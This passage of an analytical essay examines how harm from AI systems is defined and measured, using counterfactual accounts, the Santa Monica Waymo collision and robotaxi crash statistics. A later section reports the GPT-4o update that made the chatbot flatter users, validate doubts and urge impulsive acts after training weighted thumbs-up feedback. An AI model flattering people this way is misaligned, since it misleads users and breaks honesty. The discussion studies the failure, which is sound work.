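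The study can't establish that undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing. A company may have lost money and not disclosed it, or the loss may have been too small to matter to a firm the size of Alphabet. A missing disclosure also doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. The databases depend on news coverage, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more linked incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that a company's account of its own risks is a poor guide to harm to the public.

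Allmendinger and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the Netflix case well. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can often complain or sue, which makes the harm expensive for the company. When the harm falls on the public as a whole, individuals rarely have a claim. The researchers propose requiring companies to disclose harm to others even when it costs them nothing, or giving them a financial reason to prevent it. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines work only where an authority has the remit and power to impose them, and AI safety institutes, which test the models, have no power to fine.

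## What counts as harm, and compared with what

People who agree on whose losses matter can still disagree about whether a particular event was a loss. Suppose a robotaxi hits a child at 6 mph and bruises her. Her parents say the car harmed her. The company replies that a human driver in the same situation would have hit her at 14 mph, so she was better off being hit by the robotaxi. Both sides may have their facts right, but they compare the event with different alternatives. Anyone who defines failure in terms of harm has to choose between those comparisons.

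The proposal for the EU's AI Act contains more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). The paper also notes that people consulted by the European Commission wanted the Commission to define the term. Philosophers have found harm difficult to define. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones.

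### Better off otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) states that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. On this account, a robotaxi that runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg has clearly harmed her, because she would otherwise have ridden home unhurt.

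Beckers and colleagues write the account as three conditions. Let $x$ be what the agent did and $x'$ something else it could have done. Let $u$ be the person's utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good an outcome is for her. Then $x$ harms her if, for some $x'$:

- **C1.** The agent did $x$, and the outcome was $o$.
- **C2.** If the agent had done $x'$, the outcome would have been $o'$.
- **C3.** $u(o) < u(o')$.

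Bradley thought this account had two very serious problems. One is preemption, in which one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In his example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Because Batman would have died either way, C3 fails, and the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Beckers and colleagues give a military version. A drone bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for the camp of a rebel group that was about to kill all the refugees. Nobody would accept "they were about to die anyway" as proof that the drone did them no harm.

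The other problem is telling harm apart from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so all three conditions hold and Batman counts as having harmed him. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company harms everyone it could have given a free ride.

### A default to fall below

Beckers and colleagues think that they can repair the account with a better theory of causation and a default utility.

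The usual test for causation is whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Batman's heart attack fails this test because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Halpern's definition relaxes the test by letting us hold some other facts as they actually were when we imagine the cause away. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

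The default utility, $d$, is the level of wellbeing against which we measure the outcome. Doing $x$ harms a person if, for some alternative $x'$:

- **H1.** $u(o) < d$.
- **H2.** Doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than some other outcome $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

The harm is *strict* if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** $u(o) \leq u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would have followed if the agent had done $x'$.

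H1 requires the person to end up below the default. H2 requires the action to have caused this outcome in place of a better one. When we check H2, we may hold other facts fixed, as we did with the cannonball. H3 requires that the person would have been no worse off under a different action, with everything else left to unfold as it would have rather than held fixed. The outcomes $o'$ and $o''$ are usually the same, so harm and strict harm rarely differ.

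Under H1, Batman doesn't harm Robin in the golf club example. Robin isn't entitled to expect clubs in the story, so the default is that he has none, and he hasn't fallen below it. But if Robin were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly include them, and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

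H2 is necessary because the default may be impossible to achieve. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient with an incurable disease and gives him a few good months. The patient is much worse off than the default of being alive and healthy, but the surgeon could not have produced a better outcome, so the operation didn't harm him.

Arguably, this only moves the argument to the choice of the default $d$, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. They accept that reasonable people will choose differently and regard this as a strength. That seems right in the waiter example, since people who disagree about whether the diner harmed the waiter mostly disagree about what waiters are entitled to expect. Leaving the choice open is less helpful to a regulator, who has to pick one default and defend it.

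### The car and the fence

Harm and strict harm differ in the main example of Beckers and colleagues. An autonomous car on a motorway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to respond to a warning, so the software doesn't warn the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely.

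| Action | What happens to Bob | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence ($F = 1$) | Injured | 0.5 |
| Do nothing ($F = 0$) | Severely injured | 0 |
| Warn Bob ($F = 2$) | Unhurt, according to Bob | 1 |

Suppose the manufacturer gave the software only two options, the fence and doing nothing, and the default is that Bob is unhurt, so $d = 1$. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1.

For H2, let $FH$ be 1 if the car hits the fence and $CH$ be 1 if it hits the stationary car. With the stationary car in the way, the equations are

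$$FH = F, \qquad CH = 1 - FH.$$

In what actually happened, $F = 1$, so $FH = 1$ and $CH = 0$. If we hold $CH$ at 0 and change $F$ to 0, the car hits neither the fence nor the stationary car, and Bob's utility is 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, and H2 holds. The scenario is physically absurd, since a car that does nothing would hit the stationary car. But it isolates the fence's effect on Bob, just as holding the cannonball fixed isolated the heart attack's effect on Batman.

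H3 fails. If the car had really done nothing, $CH$ would have been 1 and Bob's utility would have been 0, which is less than 0.5. So the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because it prevented something worse. (Under C1–C3, with the same two options, the car did not harm him at all, which leaves the manufacturer with nothing to justify.)

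Bob counters that if the car had warned him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and nobody would have been hurt. With the warning as the alternative, H3 holds because 0.5 is less than 1, and the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer agree about what the car did, how bad each outcome is and what the default should be, but they disagree about which actions were available.

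Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this, but we can take it a little further, because it contains two separate disagreements. One is about Bob's driving. Suppose a warning would have saved him with probability $q$ and otherwise left him with a utility of 0. Its expected utility is then $q$, so a warning was the better choice for Bob only if $q$ was above 0.5. That is a factual question, and 8 seconds may not have been enough for most drivers. (It also leaves out the people in the oncoming lane.)

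The other disagreement is whether a manufacturer may decide which options go on the list. If only programmed options count, a manufacturer can avoid strict harm by programming fewer. This car's list, for example, omits braking. At 70 mph, a car 8 seconds from an obstacle is about 250 metres away, and it can normally stop in less than half that distance. Someone judging the design should therefore include whatever a feasibly better car could have done. This is the same condition used earlier to decide whether the design behind an accident was poor.

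### Default action or default utility

Richens and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an action. They measure the harm of an action $a$ by comparing the person's utility with what it would have been under a default action $\bar{a}$:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar{a}) - U(a)\}\big].$$

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Because of the maximum with zero, only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action count towards the harm, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

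They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills no one, whereas half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it. With "no treatment" as the default action, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

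An algorithm that maximises survival can't tell these treatments apart. Richens and colleagues suggest giving it the objective

$$V = U - \lambda h,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm receives. With $\lambda = 1$, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar penalty for systems that make a series of decisions, based on how often an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. In their toy example with four patients, always choosing surgery over medication gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off in half of the decisions. Using medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate.

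One problem with measuring harm against a default action, as Beckers and colleagues point out, is that an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, so the harm is zero. If harm is measured against a default utility instead, the doctor harmed the patient, though probably without doing anything wrong.

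The same thing could easily happen with cars. If a regulator chose "drive as the traffic laws require" as the default action, a robotaxi that obeyed the law could run people over without counting as having harmed them. The default utility avoids this result because it doesn't depend on what the car did. But it is harder to measure, because an engineer can't simulate what a pedestrian is entitled to expect in the way they can simulate a default action and measure the difference. The default action is therefore probably more practical for training a system, but the default utility is safer for deciding after a collision whether somebody was harmed, because a company can't satisfy it just by following its own procedures.

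### Comparisons that go in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to minimising this kind of harm when there are more than two options. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. death
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
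4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

The hypothetical treatments give these results:

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6 of patients) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Resists strong antibiotics (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

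A trial can't show how the same patient would have fared on two treatments, so Sawant and Stensrud calculate the range of patients who could have done better on one than the other, given the results. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But after both switches, between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would be worse off than with no treatment.

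The circle would remain even if a patient's result on one treatment told us nothing about their result on another. The three proportions would then be 7/12, 7/12 and 25/36, all more than half. The circle has the same structure as the robotaxi vote in the previous section, where each option lost to another, but with patients' possible outcomes in place of voters.

The comparisons go in a circle because the rule counts how many people do better or worse and ignores by how much, so escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud prefer "interventionist harm", under which a treatment is harmful if its average, or expected, utility is lower than that of the existing treatment. These comparisons can't go in a circle because each treatment has a single expected utility.

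Those numbers depend on the choice of utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with 6, followed by weak ones with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, with no treatment at about 6.7, weak antibiotics at about 5.8 and strong ones at 5. Sawant and Stensrud report that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any order, even though everyone ranks the six outcomes the same way.

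Their objection applies to a rule that counts people without weighing their losses and changes its baseline from one comparison to the next. Richens and colleagues account for the size of each loss, and if they compare every option with one fixed default action, each option also gets a single number. But companies often do use a moving baseline, because they compare new software with the version it replaces. Suppose engineers replay the same thousand traffic scenes with each release and accept it if more scenes improve than get worse. Version 2 could beat version 1, and version 3 could beat version 2, even though version 1 would have beaten version 3. Engineers can avoid this by scoring how bad each result is, or by also testing each release against the original version.

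Expected utility has limits too. It gives the same value to both treatments with 80% survival, even though one of them kills people who would have lived. Because it describes averages, it also can't show whether a treatment harmed a particular patient. It suits decisions that designers make before they know who will be affected, but a claim that a car harmed somebody needs a comparison for that person.

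### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove on empty. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated what happened next, and its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes it. The robotaxi turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

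Waymo defended the car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying that it detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

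To compare baselines, suppose for illustration that the girl's utility is 1 if nothing hits her, 0.9 if a car hits her at 6 mph, and 0.6 if a car hits her at 14 mph.

| What the robotaxi is compared with | What happens to the girl | Her utility | Effect of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive human driver, also at 17 mph | Hit at about 14 mph | 0.6 | 0.3 better |
| The same robotaxi, approaching more slowly | Probably not hit | 1 | 0.1 worse |
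| No car | Not hit | 1 | 0.1 worse |

#### An attentive human driver

Waymo's modelled human is a demanding standard in some ways. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe a reference driver who is never impaired and is always watching the conflict. They acknowledge that no real population of drivers performs this well, since everybody sometimes looks away. The model also simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, whereas a person has to choose one beforehand. A typical driver might therefore have done worse than 14 mph.

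But the model covers only how a driver responds after someone else does something surprising. The modelled human is already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears, because the robotaxi was. The comparison is good evidence that the robotaxi braked well, but not that 17 mph was a sensible speed at that spot.

Kusano and colleagues treat children differently when they measure collision severity. For most pedestrians, they count a simulated collision as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury is at least 10%. For children, the threshold is 1.5%. A careful driver makes a similar allowance before any collision by slowing down where children are likely to be.

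#### A slower approach

The car hit the girl in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

We can roughly estimate what a lower speed would have done. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The robotaxi's fell by

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 289 - 36 = 253.$$

The square of 15 is 225, which is less than 253. A car that braked just as hard from the same point at 15 mph would therefore have stopped in about nine-tenths of the distance, before reaching the girl. She had also come from the robotaxi's left and was nearly past it when its right side hit her, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

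This estimate uses rounded speeds and assumes that the car would have been in the same place when the child appeared. A car that had driven more slowly since the corner would have been further back. As with the fence, the comparison requires deciding what to hold fixed. Still, driving only 2 mph slower might have let the car stop before hitting her.

#### No car

Without any car on the street, the girl would have crossed safely. But this baseline makes almost every collision a harm, so it doesn't help engineers choose between designs. It's also less clear than it looks, because the robotaxi was there to give somebody a ride to that address. Without Waymo, that person would probably have come in a car with a human driver, who might have been attentive or looking for somewhere to turn round.

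#### The definitions applied

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the robotaxi harmed the girl compared with a slower approach or no car, but benefited her compared with the attentive human. The result also depends on the comparison when we measure harm against a default action. The harm is 0 if the default is to brake as the modelled human does, and 0.1 if it is to approach at 15 mph.

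Under H1–H3, the natural default utility is 1, since a child outside her school can reasonably expect not to be run into, even if she crosses carelessly. H1 then holds because 0.9 is less than 1. If a slower approach was available and would have spared her, H2 and H3 also hold, and the robotaxi strictly harmed her. If the only alternative was to brake as late as the modelled human, H2 fails because later braking would only have made the collision worse. With the fence and the stationary car, we could hold one collision fixed and remove the other, but here there is only one collision, at a higher or lower speed.

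Waymo and its critics are therefore in much the same position as the manufacturer and Bob. They can agree about the girl's injuries and the car's braking but still disagree about which actions were available, because Waymo starts its comparison when she steps out and a critic starts at the corner. The critic's starting point seems better for judging the design, because the company chose how fast its cars drive past a school and a lower speed was feasible.

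Whether the car should have slowed down depends on expected utility. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about 1.75 seconds longer. If a child runs out in front of a car once in every 100,000 trips past a school, slowing down every time adds about 49 hours of delay, spread across those trips, for each child it protects. Many people would accept that, particularly when the car is empty. Others might prefer to slow down only when there is a queue of parents' cars. We can't tell from a fleet's overall record whether slowing down is worthwhile on a particular street, even if the record is as good as Waymo's. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) put the rate of police-reportable crashes for Waymo's driverless cars 68% below that of human drivers.

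#### A benchmark that can anticipate

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a new reference model, developed with Delft University of Technology. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) notes that the 14 mph figure came from the company's previous model. According to Waymo (2026), the new model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. Judging the approach to the school as well as the braking requires a model with that ability.

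The published tests don't yet cover a child hidden behind an SUV. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to give way at a junction. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations, and it then reproduced drivers' behaviour at the junction without further changes, which is encouraging. But none of the tests included a pedestrian. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, so an independent test on scenes outside schools would be especially valuable.

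#### What the regulators asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the collision. NHTSA (2026) asked whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits, and how the company responded after the impact. These questions are much more about whether the car should have approached more slowly than about its braking.

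The two agencies describe the scene slightly differently. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB, which had video from the school's camera and from the car itself, describes a line of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. In either case, a careful driver outside a school at 8:30 a.m. would expect children to climb out of those vehicles.

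NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary report in March 2026, and it intended to issue safety recommendations. Both investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, which a later section covers.

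To classify the Santa Monica collision, it would be most useful to know how Waymo intended its cars to drive on that street. If Waymo meant them to pass a queue of school traffic at 17 mph, the car was driving as its designers wanted until the girl appeared, and the requirement needs to change. If Waymo meant the car to slow down and it didn't, investigators should look for the fault in its training or software.

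## Judging a system over the long term

The collision in Santa Monica looks like a failure if we judge the robotaxi by that one morning, but over several years its fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would. A longer view can also count against a system that pleases everyone for a month but does damage over ten years.

### One collision in a safer fleet

In a hypothetical city, human drivers would injure 100 people a year on certain trips, and robotaxis that take over those trips injure 20. One of the 20 is a woman on a cargo bike, which the car misclassified as a parked trailer. The city is better off with the robotaxis, but the collision still counts as a failure of the car because training on more cargo bikes would have prevented it.

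The company and the regulator had also, in a sense, already accepted this cost, since both knew that the cars would injure somebody. But they accepted a rate of injury without knowing about this defect. Once engineers have found the defect and can fix it, they can't use the original decision to excuse the next cargo-bike collision. Anyone who wants to leave the defect in place has to make and defend a new decision. By contrast, the unlucky car described earlier had the right costs and judged the evidence perfectly. Its collision with the pedestrian was an accepted cost and not a failure, because no feasible change would have helped.

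Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute in a hospital. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and he dies. His family says a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the family should compare his death only with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. The hospital's argument defends the policy well, but it doesn't show that the patient lost nothing. A better policy mostly saves different people from the ones it hurts, and the woman on the cargo bike might have ridden home safely among human drivers.

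One collision can matter more to a designer than millions of safe miles. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes, which later sections examine, were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes. Society may have reason to tolerate early crashes more than the designer does, at least if they don't turn the public against the technology. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

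### How many miles it takes

All of this assumes that we know the fleet is safer. Showing that it causes fewer deaths takes a very long time, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show this.

Let $r$ be the human death rate per mile. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of its driving $n$ miles without a death would be

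$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

To say with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, we need this probability to be 0.05 or less, so that a fleet no better than humans would rarely do so well by luck. That gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph, and any death would lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at the same confidence level, that it is safer than human drivers.

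Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the 275 million in the formula, but the formula also requires no deaths. City Journal describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, another vehicle hit the back of a stopped robotaxi, which then hit other vehicles in a pile-up that killed one person. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was signalling. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas, where another car had struck a man and thrown him into a robotaxi.

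A fair comparison has to count every death in a crash involving these robotaxis, even when it may be hard to see what they did wrong, because the human statistics also include blameless drivers. Each death raises the mileage required. By the standard Poisson calculation for rare events, the 3 in $3/r$ becomes about 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two. At the 2013 rate, two deaths would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 578 million.

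That overstates the problem, because the 1.09 rate counts deaths, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Data from Teoh and colleagues give a closer benchmark. In the cities where Waymo operated, excluding motorways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles to show that its rate is lower. Waymo was just short of that distance in June, which is consistent with the company's statement that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

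The death rate for human drivers also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of safer vehicles. A self-driving fleet with a constant rate of 1.4 would have been safer than human drivers in 1994 but more dangerous in 2013.

The fleet's software also changes over time. Waymo's totals combine many versions, since dividing the miles would leave too few for each. Suppose a new release caused serious-injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers, about 0.21 per million miles by Waymo's benchmark. After five million miles we would expect about one such crash, which would barely change the fleet's average. An excellent long-term record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a recent update.

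### What the crash records show

Injuries are now common enough to compare with those in crashes involving human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, using the methods of its peer-reviewed 2025 study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

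| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |

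The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The two sources give very different injury rates for human drivers, partly because Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Since both find about four-fifths fewer injury crashes, the result probably doesn't depend much on which human rate is used.

An average may not show that one group fares worse. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger, more recent sample has 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

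One criticism is that the safety evidence depends partly on the company being judged. Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage figures and acknowledge that their judgments about which crashes to include were subjective. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the data who would still like outsiders to repeat some analyses that only Waymo's researchers had done. The problem is worse for other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

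Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few crashes while turning across another vehicle's path. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, they hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers. Abrupt braking could also produce this pattern by causing the cars to be hit more often, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

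Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. Among driverless cars with somebody inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole difference. From society's point of view, a crash is also less harmful when one of the cars is empty.

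The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The averages include drunk and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard proposed by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, which is a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that robotaxis will replace professional drivers, whose vehicles it describes as 14 times safer than those of the average New York driver. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* says that the report Open Plans announced, produced with a research programme at Hunter College, found that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire fleet.

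The choice of drivers makes sense, but the figure of 1.5 is very uncertain. City Journal points out that the report's 95% intervals overlap, at 0.003 to 0.040 serious crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet. The researchers also acknowledged discrepancies in the city's data. And Waymo wasn't driving in New York. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a difference in crash rates between cities may reflect the streets more than how well the drivers drive.

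Finally, a system with a lower injury rate per mile can still cause more injuries in total if it leads to many more miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. By Waymo's figures for injury crashes, injuries would rise only if more than 5.6 robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving, which seems unlikely. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving, so any crash on the way is an additional one.

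### The GPT-4o update

Crash statistics include only crashes that somebody notices, but other harm builds up through many small events, none of which looks like a failure. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, could have done this kind of harm if it had stayed in use.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them.) According to OpenAI, the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

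OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how this can happen. Someone asks whether a poor business plan is any good. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal predicts 0.5 for honesty and 0.9 for flattery. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, flattery gets the higher total when

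$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which is true when $w$ is above one-third. Below that, adding the thumbs signal makes no difference to which reply wins. Above it, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's checks before release had much the same bias as the new signal. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

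The update succeeded if we judge it by whether people liked each reply at the time, but it failed to give OpenAI what it wanted over the long run, an assistant people could trust, or to give society what it wants from a source of advice. It also seems to fail the perfect-learning test, because a model that perfectly predicted every user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been even better at choosing whom to flatter. So this was probably a specification failure in the narrow sense too.

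The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI described it as an early assessment, did not publish the weights of its reward signals, and thought that several other changes might have contributed. It also did not measure how many people the flattery had hurt. The company caught the problem within days because the flattery was so crude. A slight shift towards agreement, repeated over many updates, might have raised users' ratings without anyone complaining.

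### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observe that the usual categories of accident and misuse both focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that went wrong or the person who abused it. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and from how those incentives affect the way people build and use the technology.

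The GPT-4o update fits "accident" fairly well, since one company made one identifiable change and could reverse it. But suppose five companies' chatbots compete for users. Each company finds that slightly more agreeable replies keep people coming back, so it makes its chatbot a little more agreeable every few months. After three years, millions of people have grown used to advisers that rarely contradict them. No one abused the chatbots, and no reply departed far from what its designers wanted. A company that went back to blunt answers might lose its users to the other four.

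Traffic works in a similar way. If an empty robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger delays 600 people by one second each, nobody would call that a failure. But if a city has 10,000 such trips a day, the delays add up to about 1,667 hours daily. An investigator who examined the trips one at a time would never find the cause, which is the number of trips.

Such cases also do not easily meet the condition that a feasible design change would have prevented the harm. One company may be unable to prevent it by changing its own cars or chatbots, while a congestion charge or a common rule for all five companies could. It makes more sense to say that the whole arrangement failed, and to look for changes in prices, laws or competition as well as in the software. Companies have little reason to look for such harm themselves, and in the disclosure study discussed earlier, they almost never warned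 investors about it.

Competition and incentives contribute to nearly every accident, so analysts risk calling every failure structural and overlooking technical faults. Competition may have hurried OpenAI's release, for example, but the reward signal still needed fixing.

### How much later harm should count

Anyone who weighs benefits now against harm later has to decide how much the later harm matters. The usual tool is a discount rate, $\rho$. Harm of size $H$ that happens in $t$ years receives the weight

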